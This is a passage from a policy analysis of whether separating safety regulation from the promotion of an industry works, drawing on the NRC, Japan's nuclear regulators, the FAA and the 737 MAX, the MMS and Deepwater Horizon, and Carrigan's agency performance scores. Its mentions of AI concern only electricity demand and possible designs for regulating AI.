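Critics of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator because they no longer trusted the AEC. Utilities complained instead about delays. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, because the regulatory staff had grown by about 50% while its caseload had grown by about 600%. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and, he presumably hoped, speed it up. He also wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gave the bill's purpose as more efficient management.

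President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-438* (1974) declared that separating the AEC's licensing and regulation from its other work was in the public interest. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over those powers and got its own research office, so its staff no longer had to rely on reactor developers for every safety experiment. The Energy Research and Development Administration received the AEC's research, reactor development and weapons work. It became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

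The split changed the agency's structure more than its people. Four of the first five NRC commissioners had experience at the AEC (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). That eased the recruiting problem the Joint Committee's staff had worried about in the 1950s, but it also meant that AEC habits could carry over to the NRC.

### Three Mile Island and after

The NRC soon proved more willing than the AEC to withdraw support for favorable findings. The AEC had commissioned a large study that found the risks of nuclear power to be very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or hurricanes. Critics said the data did not support the conclusions in the study's summary, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, at a time when the industry badly needed reassuring figures.

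On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. Similar malfunctions had occurred earlier at other plants, but the NRC had never compiled that information or passed it on.

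President Carter asked a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also found the NRC too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to safety at existing ones. The second finding fits the theory of divided attention, because even a regulator with no duty to promote anything has some work that is easy to count, which for the NRC was issuing licenses.

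The NRC then stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, strengthened operator training and opened an office to study operating data. No American commercial reactor has melted down since, but the NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry also created its own safety institute after the accident. The NRC also continued to defer to companies. In 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection. When workers finally inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten most of the way through its steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

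Other critics, including Devanney, think the separate regulator became so strict that it held back nuclear construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped granting operating licenses for a time and imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, which required expensive changes. Congress came to think the agency was too slow and passed laws in 2019 and 2024 to modernize its licensing.

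But licensing had already slowed under the AEC, and utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand was growing more slowly by then, and borrowing was expensive. The NRC resumed full-power licensing in August 1980 and approved more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. It granted a low-power license to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, where the main obstacle was New York State's refusal to take part in emergency planning. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, about seven years late. The NRC's rules certainly made nuclear power more expensive. It is much less clear that splitting the AEC did, because a joint agency would also have had to respond to Three Mile Island.

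### The NRC since 2025

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to facilitate the use of nuclear technology while continuing to protect the public. It restored a little of the combined duty to promote and regulate that Congress had ended in 1974, but did not merge any agencies.

President Trump went further in February 2025, when he gave the White House budget office a role in overseeing rules written by independent agencies, including the NRC. On May 23 he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with drafts due in nine months and final rules in 18. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company could build and run a new reactor. When reconsidering radiation limits, the NRC had to consult the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, and the Department of Defense, which wants reactors for its bases.

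In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. No president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner before. The Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during the year, including the general counsel and many senior technical experts.

New appointments restored the commission to five members by the end of 2025, and Trump made one of them, Ho Nieh, chairman in January 2026. Three of the five have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Their industry experience may give them useful knowledge as well as sympathy for the companies. Nieh was an executive at a nuclear utility, but he had spent more than 20 years at the NRC and once worked as a resident inspector.

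The NRC has moved quickly under these commissioners. In March 2026 it completed a licensing process for new types of reactor 21 months ahead of the legal deadline, and by August it had produced more than 20 draft rules under Trump's order. It is also reconsidering two long-standing principles of radiation protection: that even a small dose carries a risk proportional to its size, and that doses must be kept as low as is reasonably achievable.

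In an analysis for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf blame much of this on AI companies' demand for electricity. They note that these companies want between five and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this gap has pressured regulators to shorten reviews and abandon established radiation principles without tested replacements. AI companies have also invested in nuclear suppliers, which they think could make the suppliers less attentive to safety.

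AI has probably strengthened an old campaign against slow licensing more than it created a new one. Trump's order names AI among the industries that new reactors would power, but utilities have complained about slow licensing since the 1960s, and Congress began reforming the NRC in 2019, before the AI boom. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* also objects that the Energy and Defense departments lack relevant experience with radiation limits. That is doubtful, since the Energy Department sets limits for its own nuclear sites and shares responsibility for Naval Reactors. The better objection is that both departments want more reactors.

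Nieh replies that "enabling is not a shortcut" and says the NRC is matching its rules to actual risks and adding flexibility only where plants remain safe. Some of the changes may well be sensible, because a very small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one and may not need all the same rules. It will take years of operation to find out whether the NRC has relaxed its rules too much. But a commissioner who reports an unwelcome safety finding in 2026 has less protection than one who did so in 2024. Geiger, writing in the American Nuclear Society's own magazine, concludes that the NRC's insulation from partisan politics appears to have ended.

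### Japan

In 2001 Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between the ministry's regulatory and promotional offices. The Nuclear Safety Commission, outside the ministry, reviewed the agency's work but had little direct power over utilities.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, a parliamentary inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, called the disaster man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of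 power, but the regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem.

This is the strongest evidence in either country against keeping a safety regulator with the promoters, but it does not show that moving the regulator would have been enough. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the industry ministry, yet it still relied on the utilities for its reasoning. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long power failure. According to the inquiry, it asked the utilities to write the justification for not requiring this.

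In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and comes under the Environment Ministry. The law restricts the return of its staff to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority has been willing to rule against the industry. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault under it.

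The authority has also been slow. It took about 12 years to approve one reactor at Tomari, on the island of Hokkaido. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, partly because utilities decided to retire many of the older ones, courts halted some that the authority had approved, and local governments held up others. Japan burned more imported gas and coal in the meantime, which is the kind of harm Devanney accuses safety regulators of ignoring.

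The industry ministry has since regained some influence. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on a reactor's operating life from the law governing the authority's regulation of reactors to one that the ministry administers. The authority's commissioners accepted the plan by four votes to one, after its staff had privately discussed the change with ministry officials. The authority still checks whether aging reactors are safe, but the ministry can now let a reactor run past 60 years to make up for time it spent shut down.

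## Did removing the promotional mandate work? The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress ended the conflict of duties in nuclear power by creating a separate regulator. In 1996 it made a smaller change in aviation, removing the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mandate to promote aviation without splitting up the agency. If a regulator's behavior depends on its stated mission, the FAA should then have become tougher on manufacturers. Biber's theory predicts little change unless Congress also changed which results it rewarded the agency for.

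### The 1958 instructions

The U.S. *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* put one administrator in charge of aircraft safety standards and air traffic control. It also directed him to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce". Even when regulating air commerce, he was to "best promote its development and safety". The law did not rank these aims.

Improving safety usually helps promote aviation, because people who are afraid of crashing buy fewer tickets. The two aims conflict when a safety measure would hurt a manufacturer immediately but the accident it might prevent is uncertain.

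### The DC-10's cargo door

On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure broke the cabin floor, but the crew landed safely at Detroit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* on the DC-10 that the latches had not engaged properly and that the design allowed the door to look closed anyway. It recommended changing the lock and protecting the floor against sudden pressure loss, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*.

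The FAA's western regional office began drafting an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix a plane. Then the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, spoke with Jackson McGowen, who ran the McDonnell Douglas division that made the DC-10. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts that they agreed no order was needed. The company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which recommend changes but have no legal force.

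Fifteen days after the Windsor failure, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at the subcontractor that built the fuselage, predicted in a memo that more cargo doors would open in flight and that this would usually destroy the plane. His company did not pass the warning to the FAA. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The BEA, France's accident investigator, attributed the crash to an incorrectly engaged door lock. One of the service bulletins had called for a stiffer linkage in the lock, but nobody had completed that work on the Turkish plane, according to the aviation site Pilotfriend.

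Pilotfriend also reports that McGowen feared a directive would hurt sales. That is plausible, but a hobby site is weak evidence of a private motive. Shaffer might have made the same deal under a law that mentioned only safety, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later let the owner of Davis-Besse postpone an inspection. But the 1958 law made it proper for him to consider the manufacturer's commercial prospects. A directive would have made the change a legal requirement that FAA inspectors could enforce, though it would not have guaranteed correct work.

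### An investigator with no rules to defend

The 1958 law left crash investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also awarded airline routes and had its own duty to promote aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over in 1967, but it was part of the Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA. Congress removed the NTSB from the department in a 1974 law that took effect in 1975.

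The NTSB does not certify aircraft or write safety rules, so it can blame the regulator without admitting a mistake of its own. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the NTSB faulted both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the problem during certification. FAA investigators would have had to fault their own colleagues to reach the second conclusion. Proposals for an AI incident board also separate the investigator from the regulator.

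The NTSB can only make recommendations, which the Transportation Department must answer but may reject. In 1972 the NTSB identified both of the DC-10's weaknesses, but the FAA still chose the informal deal. Most of the NTSB's work also begins after an accident, so it depends on failures that people notice and can trace.

### ValuJet and the new wording

On May 11, 1996, a fire in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the plane down in the Florida Everglades and killed 110 people. The plane was carrying oxygen generators that a contractor had packed improperly. The NTSB later blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of hold. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that the crash also drew criticism of the FAA's dual mandate.

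In March, two months before the crash, the House Transportation Committee recommended the *Federal Aviation Administration Revitalization Act of 1995* (1996), a bill to make the FAA an independent agency. Congress instead kept the FAA in the Transportation Department, and in October it enacted *Public Law 104-264*, which has a section called "Elimination of dual mandate".

The table compares the 1958 law with the current wording of two sections of federal law, *49 U.S.C. § 40101* and the nearby section titled *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

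| Subject | 1958 law | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of safety | None given | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate | So as to "best promote its development and safety" | In a way that "best promotes safety" |
| Aims to consider | "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" |
| Direct duty | "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce" | "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

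Congress had already dropped "foster" as surplus when it reorganized the code in 1994, according to the notes to *Section 40104* of the U.S. Code. The 1996 law made the other main changes. Ranking safety first was an improvement, because an administrator who traded safety for growth would now be going against the text. But the title of the section in the 1996 law overstated the change. In December 2025 the law still required the FAA to encourage civil aviation, and the heading of that duty still called it "promotion".

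Congress may not have wanted to change much. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, said a note to the legislation disclaimed any intention to change how the FAA did business. Her remark comes from a PBS page that someone reposted in a forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*. The wording in the table is consistent with her account.

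### Delegated certification

The 1958 law also let the FAA delegate much of its safety work to private people. The administrator could authorize "any properly qualified private person" to inspect and test aircraft and to issue certificates, and could withdraw this authority at any time. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best.

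For decades the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that authorizes whole companies, and experienced companies then appoint their own representatives. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing.

First, the FAA decided which parts of the certification to handle itself. In principle, it delegated familiar, low-risk designs and kept anything new or critical to safety. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA then checked the delegated parts against the agency's standards. Finally, the FAA was supposed to review their work, concentrating on the biggest risks, and issue a type certificate approving the design.

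The FAA delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers. That is more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

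The company-wide program also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists a lot of routine questions but made them harder for a worried representative to reach. Boeing paid and supervised the representatives, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure.

### What the FAA did not know

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Relying on a single sensor contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and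 Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the test. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

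In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing that it was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. The discount would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million across Southwest's orders and options.

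Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds in March 2016. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. In June 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

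The FAA originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but it later delegated that review to Boeing and so gave up a chance to learn about the system for itself.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed the following March after similar false readings. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

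### Engineers, information and distance

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the 2020 report, blamed Boeing's design and secrecy. They also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The staff replied that if two planes of a compliant design could crash within five months, the system needed repair.

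The report was partisan and deserves some caution, but much of its evidence came from Boeing's own records. Aviation authorities from several countries reached similar conclusions about the FAA in a joint review. They doubted that the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers, and found that it could not independently judge Boeing's work on MCAS. If the FAA's specialists had fully understood the system, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the plane's other controls.

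These weaknesses did not come from the FAA's mandate to promote aviation, and the 1996 law that removed it did not fix them. The law did not give the FAA more engineers, require manufacturers to disclose internal tests, or take Boeing's representatives off Boeing's payroll.

The FAA still faced pressure to help the industry after its promotional mandate was removed. In 2012 Congress required it to work with companies on problems in its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing official led the resulting committee, and the FAA expanded delegation on the committee's advice. A later reorganization was meant to make approvals faster and more predictable. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that the reorganization would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

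The FAA's closeness to Boeing was a separate problem. On at least two issues, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a survey completed in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer. Even so, better information alone might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency issued instructions for pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

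### The 2020 law and delegation since

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which this time changed how certification works. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people large manufacturers choose as representatives, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorized money for more engineers and inspectors.

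The law kept delegation, however, and Boeing still employs the people who check its designs for the FAA. An expert review required by the law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its program but that managers could still retaliate against these employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's management of the factory and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

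The FAA has used its power to take back work it had delegated. After the crashes it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA renewed Boeing's broader authorization for three years from June 2025.

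### Falling death rates under both mandates

Flying became much safer before 1996 and continued to improve afterwards. According to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers in the United States fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018.

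The old mandate did not prevent large gains in safety. The new mandate might have contributed to the faster improvement after 2007, but that improvement came more than a decade after the change, and the figure is worldwide, so one country's law could affect it only partly. Better engines, cockpit warning systems, pilot training and shared safety data also helped. Delegation existed throughout, so the record does not support abolishing it.

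American fatality rates are a particularly poor test of how well the FAA certifies planes, because they leave out people who die in American-built planes on foreign airlines, including everyone killed in the two 737 MAX crashes. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, acting administrator Dan Elwell reminded foreign regulators that US airlines had carried seven billion passengers in ten years with a single fatality.

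## Offshore drilling, and comparisons across many agencies

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency in the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed and policed the safety of their drilling. The department split MMS into three agencies after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, then merged two of them in July 2026. Because any single agency can fail for reasons specific to it, it also helps to compare many agencies.

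### Three jobs at the Minerals Management Service

MMS came out of an earlier reorganization, in 1982. According to a book review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Interior Secretary James Watt created it, to widespread approval, because the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had struggled to collect royalties alongside its research.

An oil company that wanted to drill in federal waters first bid for a lease by offering a lump sum called a bonus. It then paid rent and, once it was producing, a royalty on its oil and gas. It also needed MMS's permission to drill, and MMS inspectors visited its rigs. The Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021) reports that a single offshore program, with about 900 staff, handled leasing, permits and enforcement. A separate program collected the revenue, so safety inspectors worked more closely with the staff who leased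 the seabed than with those who collected royalties.

MMS became one of the government's largest sources of revenue after the Internal Revenue Service, according to the Washington Post's *How MMS’s partnership with industry led to failure*. In fiscal year 2008 it paid out about $23 billion from leases on land and at sea, while its entire budget, including safety work, was under $500 million. It had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 about 20 years later. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 65 to more than 600. The number of deepwater wells per inspector therefore rose from about one to about ten, in addition to the older shallow-water wells.

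### The inspector general's reports

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favored clients, and had sex and used drugs with energy company employees (Newsday, 2026). The worst of this happened in an office that took some royalties in oil and gas instead of cash and sold the fuel, and its staff were traders rather than drilling inspectors.

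A second report, in May 2010, found that some inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Much of this conduct was several years old by then.

The two reports are good evidence of personal conflicts of interest on both the revenue and safety sides, but weaker evidence about the rules for deepwater drilling, which other officials wrote. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) lists failures more directly related to those rules. MMS accepted a BP spill plan that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the Gulf's mammals. Around 2004, a consultant warned that the device meant to seal a runaway well might not work in deep water, but MMS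 required no changes.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, roughly 20 times as much as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989 (figures from Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*). A government watchdog group told Congress that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had earlier given a safety award to the rig's owner, Transocean (Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

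Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS, which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. Both bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary, who was also responsible for the department's production goals.

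### Revenue, or demand for oil?

The presidential commission on the spill partly blamed the agency's design. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission's co-chairs also told the House Natural Resources Committee that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well.

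The rules had gaps as well. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew at Macondo misread this test, and MMS neither required the test nor set a procedure for it. MMS also had no detailed rules for testing the cement. In a discussion of these gaps, reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the commission also held presidents and Congress responsible for failing to give the agency enough staff, expertise and independence. One co-chair, former senator Bob Graham, said the regulators "were consistently outmatched", according to KUNC (2011).

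Christopher Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University, places more weight on politics and less on the agency's structure. His main account is *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation he turned into a book in 2017. He accepts that conflicting goals affected MMS, but thinks critics who concentrate on them overlook what politicians and the public wanted, which for much of the period was more domestic oil. He also points out that an agency can keep conflicting jobs apart internally, as MMS did by collecting revenue mainly from Colorado and managing Gulf drilling mainly from Louisiana.

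The history of royalties helps test the two explanations. In 1995 Congress passed the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act, which let companies produce some deepwater oil and gas without paying royalties. Lawmakers evidently wanted production enough to give up some future income for it, which would have been strange if they had cared mainly about revenue. However, companies may have bid more for leases in return. In 2001 President George W. Bush also promoted production by ordering agencies to expedite energy projects.

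Carrigan's explanation also fits the timing better. MMS combined its three jobs from 1982 onward, so the combination alone can't explain why oversight fell further behind in later years, but deeper wells and a nearly constant number of inspectors can. A lawmaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing complained that MMS had trouble recruiting qualified engineers and left companies to decide how to comply with its rules.

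Limited resources do not explain everything, though. MMS could have acted on a warning about blowout devices without hundreds of new inspectors if its officials had been willing to impose an expensive requirement on the industry. Biber's theory of divided attention would predict even the shortage of inspectors, since Congress could see the revenue and the oil but not the blowouts that inspectors prevent.

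On balance, the evidence favors political demand for oil as the main cause, and the agency's structure made it easier for that demand to influence safety decisions. Separating the revenue office from the safety bureau therefore doesn't remove the main cause, because a safety bureau in the same department will face the same demand for oil.

### After the split

The split gave safety staff their own director and budget. Interior also tightened its rules for well control and blowout preventers, and required companies to have formal safety management systems. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office concluded that restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement. More than four years after the bureau opened, its investigators were still using procedures from before the spill. The new rules may well have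 made drilling safer, but a combined agency could have adopted them too.

In April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that the department would recombine its offshore leasing and safety agencies. The industry's trade association told Newsday that having separate agencies had caused inconsistencies and delays. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, expected the merger to speed up risky projects.

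Burgum signed the order on July 10. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the two bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also says reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than organizational defects in MMS. That is a selective reading of the presidential commission's findings, which blamed the companies for the immediate causes but also criticized the agency's built-in incentive to promote drilling.

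The order leaves the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. But leasing and safety were the jobs that shared a program at MMS, and a leasing official has a more direct reason than a royalty accountant to want a permit approved. The order does require the new agency's director to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement within nine months, so some internal separation may survive. A few days before Burgum signed it, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether he was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of offshore regulation had given similar warnings (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

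Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the department plans to cut the merged agency's staff and funding while greatly expanding oil and gas leasing and starting the country's first offshore mining industry. In 2025 the safety bureau carried out about 12,000 inspections of oil and gas structures.

In August, Interior proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The first came in 2020, when separate agencies still handled leasing and safety, so the separation had not stopped the administration from proposing looser rules. Later in August, the merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing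 leaving for Halliburton*), about seven weeks after the agency was formed.

### Britain and Norway

Britain separated offshore safety regulation much further from the promotion of drilling. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. At the time, the Department of Energy both encouraged oil production and regulated offshore safety. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, recommended giving safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, which took over in 1991. The Executive had no stake in oil production and already had experience with other dangerous industries.

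Cullen also recommended a new kind of regulation. Inspectors had mostly checked equipment against detailed rules. Under the new system, each operator had to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its installation. The regulator had to accept the case before the installation could operate. Britain changed its regulator and its rules within a few years of each other, so either change could have caused later improvements.

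Norway split its regulator without a comparable disaster. On January 1, 2004, it moved the safety staff of the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which also managed the country's oil resources, to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. The change was smaller than it looks, because the directorate had already answered to the oil ministry on resources and to a different ministry on safety.

The US commission found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so it is hard to blame the companies alone. But Europe's regulators differed from MMS not only in their separation from the promotion of drilling but also in their rules, expertise and relations with workers. Worker deaths are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a large blowout.

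### Scores for 144 agencies

Besides studying individual disasters, Carrigan compared the performance of federal agencies. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office rated nearly every federal program on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which measures how far a program achieved its goals. He matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, with more weight on larger programs. He classed an agency as a mixed regulator if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind.

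| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with other tasks | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulators with no other task | 11 | 63.3 |
| Agencies that do not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |

Mixed regulators scored about 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than agencies that don't regulate. But there were only 11 pure regulators, so the true gap between pure and mixed regulators could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 points. Comparing mixed regulators with all other agencies combined is more reliable, and gives a gap of 9 points. A gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. It barely changes when Carrigan adjusts for an agency's funding and political leaning, or compares agencies within the same department.

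Mixed regulators averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the rest, so the scores do not show them sacrificing regulation to their other work. An agency that neglected safety to promote an industry should score badly on its regulatory programs and well on the others. Carrigan takes the similar scores as evidence against the usual explanation of regulatory disasters. The result also makes it hard to base the case for separation on these numbers.

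Carrigan looked for another explanation in a survey of federal employees. About 29% of staff at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies. This confusion accounts for some of the gap in performance but not all of it. Not every combination of tasks is harmful. Carrigan tested six other kinds of mixture, and only the one involving services that federal employees provide directly was clearly linked to worse performance.

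Carrigan's follow-up, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. An agency would face this conflict if it helped an AI developer win export orders while testing the developer's models for dangerous flaws.

The scores have serious limits. The budget office rated agencies against goals they had helped set, so a regulator with undemanding safety goals could score well. An agency could also score well for years and then preside over a catastrophe. The ratings also had a political tilt. A difference in political leaning about as large as that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department was associated with an 11-point difference in scores. Together, political leaning, funding and the mix of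 tasks account for only about 11% of the variation among agencies.

In the book's introduction, Carrigan argues that combining regulation with other work can still be better than separating the two, even when their goals conflict, if the work requires close cooperation. For example, officials who lease seabed and officials who approve wells need to understand the same geology.

### When a government regulates another government

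An agency may also be reluctant to punish a publicly owned organization. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under two American environmental laws. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), the study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

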